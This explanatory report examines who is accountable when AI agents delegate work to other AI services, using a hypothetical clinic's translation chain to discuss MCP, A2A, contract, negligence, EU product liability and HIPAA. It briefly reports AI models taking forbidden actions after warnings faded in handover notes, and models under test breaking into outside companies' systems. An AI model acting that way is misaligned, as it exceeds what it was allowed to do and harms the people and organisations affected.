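# Who answers when AI agents delegate work to other AI services

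## What happens when an AI agent passes work to another AI service?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools and other services. Many of those services belong to other companies. For instance, an agent that books business travel may call an airline's search tool and then a hotel chain's agent, sending some of the traveller's data with each call. Each handover of work or data is called a hop, and a delegation chain is the whole sequence of hops from the person who set the task to the service that acts.

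When harm occurs after a task has been delegated several times, it is often unclear who should have prevented it, who can explain it and who owes the victim money. Legislators dealt with a version of this problem before AI agents existed. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, both contain rules for contractors who pass personal data to other contractors. How well such rules would work for agents depends on what agents do when they delegate.

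### A clinic, four vendors and two harms

A clinic might receive referral letters from other doctors, some in foreign languages. The clinic uses an agent from vendor A for its own purposes, which makes it the deploying organisation. When a letter needs translating, A's agent sends it to a translation agent that vendor B runs. B's agent calls a language model that C hosts and a tool from D that turns scanned letters into text. B found D's tool in a public registry. B, C and D provide downstream services, meaning models, tools or agents that other companies run and that receive work or data from an agent.

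| Party | Part in the chain | Deals directly with |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Deploying organisation, sets the task | Patients, A |
| A | Runs the agent that handles the letters | Clinic, B |
| B | Runs the translation agent | A, C, D |
| C | Hosts the language model | B |
| D | Offers the file-conversion tool | B |

Two things go wrong. Harm 1 is a leak. D exposes the letters of 1,000 patients, causing a loss of 200 per patient, or 200,000 in total (in dollars or euros, depending on whose law applies). Harm 2 is an error. The translation leaves out a drug allergy mentioned in the original letter, the clinic prescribes the drug, and it injures the patient.

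*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parties to such a system into five layers: the human user, the operator that configures the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. B fits two of these layers. From A's side it supplies a sub-agent, but it is also an operator with its own model, tools and policies. The paper's distinction between two maps is more useful here. One map shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where data came from and where they can go. The letters clearly reach D, but authority is harder to trace that far, because the clinic engaged A, A engaged B, and nobody above B chose D or knew of it.

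### From task to result

Before delegating, the language model inside A's agent breaks the task into smaller jobs, such as getting a translation, pulling out the diagnosis and medicines, and filing the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a test for this step. An agent should hand on a job only if somebody can verify the outcome, and should otherwise keep splitting it until the pieces can be verified. The paper offers this as a remedy for current practice, which it says relies on simple heuristics. The clinic's translation does badly on this test because nobody at the clinic can read the original to check it.

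Next, the agent needs a service for each job. Often a developer has chosen the service in advance. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes a more open arrangement, in which the agent receives the addresses of some candidate providers and fetches a short public description from each. The text of each description goes into the model's working context, and the model decides whether to call that provider without a human reviewing the decision.

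The agent then writes the request, usually in free text with data attached. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build and improve AI agents, includes a main agent that passes coding work to a sub-agent through two text fields, one for the task and one for the context. The sub-agent sees only what the main agent wrote in those fields, and every call starts a new conversation. The sub-agent's output is then added to the main agent's context and shapes its next steps.

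### MCP and A2A

Two open standards for these connections are in common use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to a tool. The tool's owner wraps it in a small program, called an MCP server, that lists what the tool can do and accepts requests in a fixed format. Any agent that uses the format can then call the tool without custom code. The project's blog published a sample request with the protocol's July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The request contains the tool's name, a search term ("otters"), the protocol version, and the name and version of the calling application. It does not identify the person or organisation whose task started the chain.

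*Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP*, published by the Model Context Protocol project in November 2026, describes a draft extension that would handle files more carefully. The calling application would ask the user before sending a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy would determine whether the application may send it. Nobody from the clinic is ever present when B passes work to D, so B's policy would apply.

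In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads, so tools for work such as a clinic's referral letters are a small minority. Stein also estimates use from downloads, and by that measure the share going to tools that change something, by editing files, sending email or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% over the period.

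The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one AI agent pass tasks to another. A company publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists what its agent can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and hand over tasks. No human has to arrange the exchange, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains. Google released A2A in April 2025. A year later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced support from more than 150 organisations and integration with the Google, Microsoft and Amazon clouds. Huawei's phone assistant, for example, uses A2A to pass long-running tasks to agents inside apps.

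Open dealing between companies that don't know each other looks much rarer. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Their search would miss cards on private networks, so the two counts are compatible. Most A2A work so far probably runs between companies that already know each other.

Finding a stranger's tool is easier, and D joined the chain that way. Suppose B used the official MCP Registry. When the registry launched, Model Context Protocol (2025) said its entries were self-reported by server maintainers. The MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* (2025) disclaim responsibility for any listed server and advise users to evaluate each one before using it. The registry's moderation policy is to remove malware, spam and servers that do not work, but to keep servers with security vulnerabilities, and it warns users to assume "minimal-to-no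 moderation". The registry's operators leave stricter vetting to other registries, including private ones that companies build on top of it. If B had limited its agent to a vetted list, D might never have seen a letter.

Neither standard specifies who answers for the result. Tomašev and colleagues point out that MCP does not address liability, and A2A has no built-in way for two agents to agree on scope, cost and liability beforehand. Under A2A, an agent would also accept a task that the other agent has marked complete, without verifying it. Agent cards can carry a digital signature, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a signed card may still contain false claims about what the agent can do.

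### Preventing, explaining and paying

"Accountability" covers three duties, and much confusion comes from treating them as one: the duty to prevent harm by choosing services with care, securing data and checking results; the duty to explain afterwards what happened; and the duty to pay. Writers on agents often mean only one of these. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility, which comes closest to the duty to explain. Tomašev and colleagues, in discussing chains of contracts, are mainly concerned with liability, and so with the duty to pay.

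In the leak, these duties fall to different companies. D was best placed to prevent it, since the letters leaked from D's systems. B could also have prevented it by picking another converter or running its own. But D is badly placed to explain anything to the patients, because it received the files from B and would learn the clinic's name only by opening the letters, which a file converter has no reason to do. The clinic knows the patients but has never heard of D, and only B's records connect the two. The patients know only the clinic's name, so they will probably send their claims there whether or not the clinic did anything wrong.

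C's model left out the allergy, but C hosts a general-purpose model and may not know that a doctor will act on the output. B sells translation and could have compared the drug names and allergies in the original and the translation. The clinic could have asked the patient. All three had a chance to prevent the injury. The party best able to explain it will be whichever one kept the original letter, the request and the translation together, but none of them may have done so.

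Nian and colleagues argue that in most deployed agent systems an auditor cannot say with confidence what happened, whether it complied with policy or who was responsible. One of their examples closely resembles the clinic's chain. An agent delegates to a second agent, which uses a third party's component, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the call, but not that the first agent began the task or that the second chose the component during the task. Such gaps can make a rule impossible to check. If the clinic forbids sending letters to any service it has not approved, and B's log has no field for approvals, no auditor can tell from the log whether B broke the rule, however many events it lists. Better delegation records would help, provided every party in the chain keeps them.

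### What distance does

The clinic cannot inspect D and would struggle to obtain the right to. Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons why monitoring stops at the first link. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, so A has terms with B but none with D. B may not want to reveal its suppliers to its client. The parties may also use different monitoring tools, or have privacy obligations that apply to only one link. Tomašev and colleagues propose instead that each party monitor the next one down and send a signed report back up. B would vouch for D, and A would check that B had done so. This depends on how well B checks D, so they suggest that an outside body certify B's checking.

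D does not know the clinic either, so it cannot fit its safeguards to the data. A company might delete medical letters within the hour if it knew what they were, but leave them on a server for months if it mistook them for restaurant menus.

Agents can also lose context at each handoff, and researchers have begun to measure this loss. In *AppSci-Bench*, two strong models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each failed to pass on a needed detail in 4 of 18 builds, and weaker models failed more often. Builds with such a loss averaged 0.18 on compliance, against 0.44 for the rest.

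Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how warnings like the allergy weaken when they are passed on. A reviewing model spotted a condition that must stop an action, such as a missing approval. A second step wrote a handover note, and an executing model acted on the note without seeing the full policy record. When the note carried the condition in full, the executing model never took the forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the notes no longer presented the condition as binding, and the model took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Often the note still mentioned the problem, but only as a caveat, as if "allergic to penicillin" had become "some past reaction to antibiotics", which may not stop a prescription. The tasks were synthetic and the multiple handovers were simulated, so these rates show how easily compression can weaken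 a warning but are weak evidence of how often real chains lose one.

The remedy depends on where the loss comes from. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents learn the hidden rules of 56 small interactive worlds, with each agent leaving a 300-character note for the next. Depending on the model, the chains lost between 19% and 48% of what a single agent gained from its full history. Changing agents caused no loss when the successor received the complete record. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. When each writer could consult the complete record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest.

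Liu therefore advises writing every summary afresh from the record. But while the clinic can best protect against a dropped allergy by sending the whole letter down the chain, perhaps with the patient's history, it can best prevent a leak by sending as little as possible. Tomašev and colleagues see the same trade-off in delegation generally, since good performance often requires full context and techniques that hide the data need extra computation.

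### The accountability vacuum

Tomašev and colleagues argue that long chains may end in an accountability vacuum. They picture a user who gives a task to a personal assistant, which delegates to another agent, and so on down to a service that finally acts. The further that act is from the user's intention, the less feasible or reasonable it is to expect the user to audit whoever performed it. The agents in between do not make up for this, because current models comply with nearly any request that trips no safety rule. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the "zone of indifference" in the study of organisations, the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. A small misunderstanding at one hop can therefore pass through all the later ones. In D's case, a request to convert a file would give the tool no reason to refuse.

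The paper bases this argument on structure, without counting cases, and also offers a partial answer to it. Under its proposal, liability would follow the contracts. A client would hold its direct contractor responsible for the entire job, even if a subcontractor was at fault, and the contractor could then recover the money from the subcontractor. For the leak, the clinic would claim its 200,000 from A, A from B, and B from D. If every contract held, there would be no vacuum. But B would be left with the loss if its only agreement with D was a page of terms disclaiming all liability, or if D was a lone developer with no assets. If B's contract with A caps what B owes, part of the loss would move back to A, and perhaps to the clinic or its patients. Tomašev and colleagues would add a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, and "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either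 accept liability for everything downstream or stop and ask for new authority.

When no one is accountable at the far end of a chain, the blame can also fall on whichever human is nearest. The paper warns of a "moral crumple zone", where an organisation puts a person into the chain to absorb the liability without giving them meaningful control over the outcome. A clerk at the clinic who approves forty letters a morning, translated from languages they cannot read, would be in that position.

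## Who pays for the harm under general law?

Neither the EU nor the US has a general statute on who pays when a chain of AI agents causes harm. The patient who received the wrong drug must therefore rely on law made for employees, contractors and manufactured goods. Suppose the injury costs the patient 500,000. They will probably claim first from the clinic, and whether A, B or C then bears some of the cost depends on contract, agency law, negligence and product liability. D is unlikely to have to pay, since its tool converted the letter correctly and the mention of the allergy was lost later, in C's model.

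### Contract

Companies use contracts to settle in advance who will bear a loss. A vendor may give its customer an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain claims against the customer. Vendors also commonly cap what they owe, often at a multiple of the fees, and disclaim liability for some kinds of loss entirely.

Suppose a court orders the clinic to pay the 500,000. A's contract with the clinic caps A's liability at 30,000, B's contract with A caps B's at 10,000, and C's standard terms exclude medical use. The clinic recovers 30,000 from A, A recovers 10,000 from B, and B recovers nothing from C. The clinic therefore bears 470,000 of the loss, A 20,000, B 10,000 and C nothing, although C's model made the mistake and B could most easily have caught it. Because translating a letter costs very little, any cap based on fees will be tiny compared with the damages for an injury.

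The patient signed none of these contracts, so the caps do not limit their claim. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that such arrangements "do not bind consumers or regulators". Courts may also scrutinize a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice. But the contracts only divide the cost of compensation among the companies. The patient usually can't enforce A's promises to the clinic, so they need a legal basis other than contract for their claim.

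In open chains, it may be unclear whether a contract exists at all. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* treats as unsettled whether a shopper whose AI agent clicks through a company's terms of use had notice of those terms and consented to them. B would face much the same question if its agent had found C unaided and accepted C's exclusion of medical use.

### Agency law

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent cannot be a legal agent, because software is not a legal person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If software sends a letter, the law treats whoever was using the software as the sender.

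In 2022 the chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight after a death in the family and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline's policy did not allow that, and it refused the refund. It then argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. Its decisions do not bind other courts, but *Legal Framework for AI Agent Liability Remains Undefined*, which summarises an analysis by the law firm Venable, treats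 the case as a sign that courts have begun to assign responsibility for what AI systems do.

A German court came to the same conclusion in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves. A or B might try that defence against a doctor who trusted a translation, with a better chance of success, because doctors, unlike people using a search engine, have a professional duty to check for allergies.

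Both cases involved one company and its own system. C's model is a harder case because C runs it but B wrote the request, so either could count as the person using it.

The patient could also argue that one company is liable for another's wrong, which is called vicarious liability. The usual test is control. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work because it has the right to direct how they do the work. An independent contractor decides how to do its own work, so the customer is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence. A looks like a contractor because it sells the same service to many clinics and runs it as it likes. B has the same relationship to A, and C to B. Under this test, the clinic is liable for the doctor it employs but not for the companies further down the chain. Exceptions include duties that a party cannot legally delegate, and some courts hold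 that hospitals owe their patients such a duty. HIPAA also has its own agency rule.

AI agents may make the control test harder to apply. If a clinic writes step-by-step instructions for A's agent, chooses its tools and sets its limits, the clinic directs the work more closely than most customers direct a contractor. It is an open question whether this amounts to control over A or only over a piece of A's software.

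In agency law, the *Restatement* allows a legal agent to appoint a subagent only with the principal's authority, and makes the agent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If A were the clinic's legal agent and B were A's subagent, A would answer to the clinic for B's mistakes. Much would depend on what the clinic had authorised. Frankfurt Kurnit, writing about consumers' agents, expects the answer to depend on the authority the consumer gave, expressly or by implication, and on whether the set-up led outsiders to believe that the agent had authority. A clinic that buys a letter-handling service has arguably agreed to the use of some translator, but it is much harder to argue that it agreed to whatever tool an agent might find in a public registry.

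### Mobley v. Workday

US discrimination law offers a way to sue a vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. The federal statutes he relies on prohibit discrimination by an "employer", which they define to include "any agent of" an employer.

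Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that a vendor can count as an employer if its customers have handed it a job that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting candidates, even if software does the rejecting. Under the same test, a company that sells spreadsheets is not a legal agent merely because an employer uses one to filter out older applicants, nor is an email provider merely because it delivers the rejections, since neither product takes part in the decision.

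Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer conceded that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. The court concluded that if the vendor wasn't liable either, it appeared that nobody would be. The same problem can easily arise in a delegation chain, because the company that sees a fault is often several steps away from the company that acts on the faulty output.

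The order also uses control differently from the ordinary test. A customer is normally not liable for the mistakes of a contractor it does not control. Lin reasoned that holding Workday liable would not merely duplicate its customers' liability, partly because the plaintiff had not alleged that those customers tightly controlled Workday's tools.

In June 2026 Lin applied similar reasoning to California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that its liability as a legal agent depended on its customers' liability. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin disagreed and held that Workday is directly liable for regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf. A victim could therefore sue the vendor without proving that the vendor's customer broke the law.

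These rulings decide only that the claims may go ahead. Workday calls the claims false. It denies that its tools make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On 10 November 2026 it asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday added that two different companies had built the three disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If that is right, this is also a small delegation chain, and Workday's defence rests partly on the chain's length. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. The hearing on Workday's motion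 to break up that group is set for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

The patient could not use these statutes, because a missed allergy is not employment discrimination. A court that borrowed the function test for medical cases would probably start with A, whose agent extracts diagnoses and medicines and files them, as clinic staff used to do. D's converter resembles the email program. B and C fall between A and D, because translation affects what the doctor reads but doesn't involve making decisions about the patient.

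### Negligence

Negligence looks more promising because it depends on what each company did and requires neither a contract with the patient nor control over another company. The patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

The clinic may have chosen or supervised A badly, for example by never asking who translated the letters or by not testing the service on letters it could check. Its doctor may also have prescribed without asking about allergies. That would be ordinary medical negligence, which is much easier to prove, so most of these claims will probably be resolved without examining the AI's role.

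If the patient does go further, A is vulnerable because it designed its service to pass on the translation without requiring a check against the original, and B because it did not make that check itself. C can argue that it had no reason to expect a doctor to use the output, but this defence would be weaker if C advertised the model for medical work.

Courts do not generally hold a company negligent for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI produces outcomes its developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate. But a company can foresee a kind of error without predicting the exact one. After Sun and colleagues' experiments on warnings that fade in handover notes, a vendor would struggle to argue that the omission of a patient's allergy was unforeseeable. Frankfurt Kurnit also cautions in the PYMNTS article that care considered reasonable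 now may look negligent once industry standards are established.

Proof may be the bigger obstacle. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that spreads a task over thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the decisions. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports Weinstock's view that this makes liability difficult to assign. The clinic's chain is far shorter, but a patient still has to learn that B and C exist before suing them.

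Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Connecticut's rule is narrower. Mills reports that, since 1 October 2026, employers there cannot use AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. B could not argue that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that C supplied a bad model and that the doctor should have asked. Srinivasan (2026) points out that the statute leaves open how courts should divide liability when agents from several developers combine without direct human authorisation.

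How liability is divided can determine whether the patient is fully compensated. Suppose a court assigns 40% of the fault to the clinic, 40% to B, and 10% each to A and C, and B is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the patient loses B's 200,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient may claim the whole 500,000 from the clinic, which must then try to recover B's share from a bankrupt company. US states differ on which rule applies.

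### Product liability

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the care its maker took. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should answer for any harm their agents cause, or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. American plaintiffs can allege that an agent had a defective design, too few safeguards or inadequate warnings, and Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI on such a theory, according to PYMNTS. Whether software counts as a product remains disputed in many US courts.

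The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. So does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so if A sold its system before then, the patient would have to rely on the 1985 directive.

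The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but it excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. The patient's injury qualifies, but the leak from D does not, because a leak neither destroys nor corrupts data. Claims for the leak belong under the GDPR.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. B's best defence may be that its software worked and only the text was wrong. The directive's recitals exclude information as such from the notion of a product. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed harmful health advice, in that case to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient would answer that B's product is software,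 not a newspaper, and that software which drops allergies from medical letters is itself unsafe. The patient's reading seems better, since most defects in a translation system can appear only in its text, but courts have yet to settle the question.

The rules on components matter most for a chain. A component can be an intangible item, such as a model, or a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the makers of both can be liable, but only if the component was integrated or connected within the product manufacturer's control. That includes connections that others make with the manufacturer's authorisation or consent.

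| Party | Likely position in the patient's claim | Probable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | User of the product, so not liable as a manufacturer | None needed under the directive |
| A | Manufacturer of the letter-handling agent | B's service was outside A's control |
| B | Manufacturer of the translation agent, and supplier of a component or related service to A | The fault lay in information, not in software |
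| C | Manufacturer of a component, the language model | B's design, without a check, caused the defect |

A's defence is weak if its developers picked B in advance, and stronger if the agent found B while working on the letter. In that case, A might say that it never consented to this connection, and the patient might reply that A consented to all such connections when it built an agent able to make them. C's defence has a basis in the directive, which exempts the maker of a component if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

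If the claim succeeds, the directive removes most of the problems in the contract example. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. If several manufacturers are liable, the patient may claim the whole 500,000 from any of them, and whoever pays can seek shares from the rest. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component may still agree in advance not to seek a share from that company. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, so a business that uses a hobbyist's tool may have to pay the full amount itself. Courts can also order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if it does not, which would help a patient who has never seen B's logs.

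The EU has no matching reform for negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault and causation easier to prove in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. A patient who blames the clinic for choosing A carelessly must therefore rely on national law, which differs between member states.

### Article 25 of the AI Act

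The EU's AI Act deals with duties rather than compensation, but a breach of those duties can help show that a company was careless or its product defective. The act distinguishes providers, which develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use a system under their own authority. Most of a provider's duties concern high-risk systems. Hennis notes that deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to competent people.

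According to Hennis, a deployer can become the provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A clinic that used a general office assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first could acquire a provider's duties. Under the article as adopted in 2024, the original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

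The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its duties. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The article does not require suppliers to impose the same terms on their own suppliers. If A's agent were high-risk, A would need such an agreement with B, but B would not have to pass its terms on to D. A tool that only translates letters is probably not high-risk, however.

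### The dispute over gaps

In a speech on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" with wills of their own. He argued that people don't treat a tool as the problem when it has only carried out its user's instructions. Hennis reports that Ferguson also said that where companies had described systems as beyond human control, audit trails later showed the systems carrying out somebody's instructions. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Ferguson considers it too early for new laws. This fits the White House's position, which Stanciuc (2026) sums up in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* as a preference for lawsuits over new rules.

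Ferguson's rule is hard to apply to the clinic because almost everyone in the chain gave an instruction. The clinic told A's agent to handle the letters, A's agent wrote a request to B's, and B's agent prompted C's model. The case also differs from Ferguson's example, in which a tool does what someone told it to do. The patient was injured because C's model left out the allergy, which nobody had told it to do.

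Hennis divides responsibility by control. The developer answers for the design, the defects and the limits it declared, and the deployer answers for the task, the access it granted and the supervision. This works well for two parties. But A is a developer in its dealings with the clinic and a deployer when it uses B's service, and B likewise has both roles between A and C. A court would have to examine each relationship separately.

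Other writers think the law is inadequate. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. C's position partly supports the concern about model developers. C has no contract with the patient, can say that it did not foresee medical use, and can blame B's design under the EU directive. Ferguson's record may also reassure C. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson, as a commissioner in 2024, opposed penalising Rytr for making an AI writing tool that customers could use to write fake reviews. The FTC later cancelled its order against the company.

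The need to prove intent creates another gap. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models under test entered outside companies' systems in 2026. The most likely defendants are the developers that ran the tests, for negligent containment. Hacking law fits less well. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the main US hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, which is hard to show if no human meant the agent to go there.

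The gap would be even wider if B had used an openly published model that thousands of developers copy and modify. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, compare such models to foxes in medieval English law, which people tolerated although nobody owned them. According to Farrar, the three would still hold a creator liable for knowingly sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. Bad translation alone would meet neither condition, so the patient could seek compensation only from B, A and the clinic.

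An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, argues that imposing liability on developers too readily could delay useful systems, because society may gain more from AI's improvement than its early users will pay for. This argument is stronger for C, whose model serves thousands of purposes, than for B, which sells translations and could have checked this one for a few cents.

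## How does HIPAA bind each contractor in a chain?

HIPAA regulates contractors before a loss occurs, whereas general liability law mostly applies afterward, when a court works out who was careless. Every company that handles patients' data for a clinic, however far down the chain, has duties that a federal regulator can enforce, and each must sign a contract with the next before passing the data on. These rules make it fairly clear who was at fault for the leak at D, but they do much less to compensate the patients.

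### Business associates and their subcontractors

HIPAA covers protected health information (PHI), which is information that identifies a person and concerns their health, their care or payment for that care. It applies first to "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data, and providers that send health information electronically for purposes such as insurance claims. Suppose the clinic bills insurers electronically, which makes it a covered entity.

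A business associate is a person or company outside the covered entity's workforce that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on its behalf. *General Administrative Requirements*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), extends the term to a subcontractor that does the same for another business associate. A subcontractor is anyone outside the workforce "to whom a business associate delegates a function, activity, or service". So A, B, C and D can all be business associates. The definition applies to people and organisations, so A's AI agent cannot be one. The duties fall on the company that runs the agent.

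HIPAA's definition of a business associate has included subcontractors only since 2013. The law originally applied only to covered entities, and a contractor owed whatever its contract required. The HITECH Act of 2009 made business associates directly liable, so a regulator can penalise them whatever their contracts say. The US health department, HHS, put the act into effect through the Omnibus Rule. *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), the rule's official text, explains why it includes subcontractors. If the duties ended with the first contractor, protection would lapse as soon as that contractor outsourced the work, and the contractor might escape liability by doing so.

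Many commenters objected that Congress had not authorised direct liability for subcontractors and that it would drive them out of health care. Bloomberg Law's *New HIPAA Regulations* (2013) also complained that HHS had "unilaterally broadened the scope of potential liability". HHS replied that Congress wanted to protect health information in the hands of anyone who receives it to help a covered entity do its work. When some commenters asked whether the rules would stop at the first subcontractor, HHS answered that the duties continue "no matter how far 'down the chain' the information flows".

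A company becomes a business associate through what it does with PHI, even without a signed contract. A company that stores PHI is one even if it never looks at the records. D could be one too, although it has never heard of the clinic. A company that merely carries data, as a courier carries letters, is exempt. It isn't always clear whether an AI service qualifies for that exemption, but suppose C and D do not.

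Some recipients of PHI are not business associates, such as a specialist who receives a patient's letter to treat the patient, or a law firm to which B sends a few letters because B itself needs legal advice. In the law firm's case, B needs only the firm's assurance that it will keep the letters confidential and report any breach of confidentiality.

### A contract at every hop

The eCFR's *Security and Privacy* allows the clinic to give PHI to A only after obtaining "satisfactory assurance" that A will protect it. The two must record this in a written contract, called a business associate agreement. A needs the same assurance and contract from B, and B needs them from C and D. The clinic does not need an agreement with B, C or D.

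Each agreement must set out how the contractor may use the data. With narrow exceptions, it cannot permit anything HIPAA would forbid the clinic to do. The contractor promises to safeguard the data, report any use the agreement does not allow, open its records to HHS, and return or destroy the data when the agreement ends, if feasible. It also promises to bind its subcontractors to "the same restrictions and conditions" that apply to it. This is a flow-down duty, meaning each company must impose its own obligations on the next. If the clinic's agreement prohibits A from training models on the letters, A must put the same prohibition in its contract with B, and B must put it in its contracts with C and D.

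HIPAA does not require a contractor to name its subcontractors or get the clinic's approval before using them. Nor does it require an agreement to include a right to inspect the contractor, an indemnity or insurance. The clinic can negotiate for these, but it may not know that B and D exist even if everyone in the chain complies with HIPAA. HHS expected the contracts to take little work. It estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 business associates would have to revise their subcontracts, at a total cost of $21 million to $42 million. That is $84 each, enough to pay for adapting a standard form but not for much negotiation.

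A company remains responsible after it signs an agreement. If it knows of a pattern of serious violations by its direct contractor, it must take reasonable steps to stop them and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible. The clinic has this duty towards A, and A has it towards B. But the rules on these agreements do not require a company to look for violations.

HIPAA also requires covered entities and business associates to make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI they share to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Disclosures to a health care provider for treatment are exempt, so the clinic could send a specialist the patient's whole history. A and B are not providers, so the limit applies to them. The translation probably requires the whole medical text, since omitting part of it could conceal an allergy. But D's tool only turned images into text, so B could perhaps have masked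 the patient's name and address first. That would have made a leak less harmful without affecting the translation.

### What the regulator can enforce

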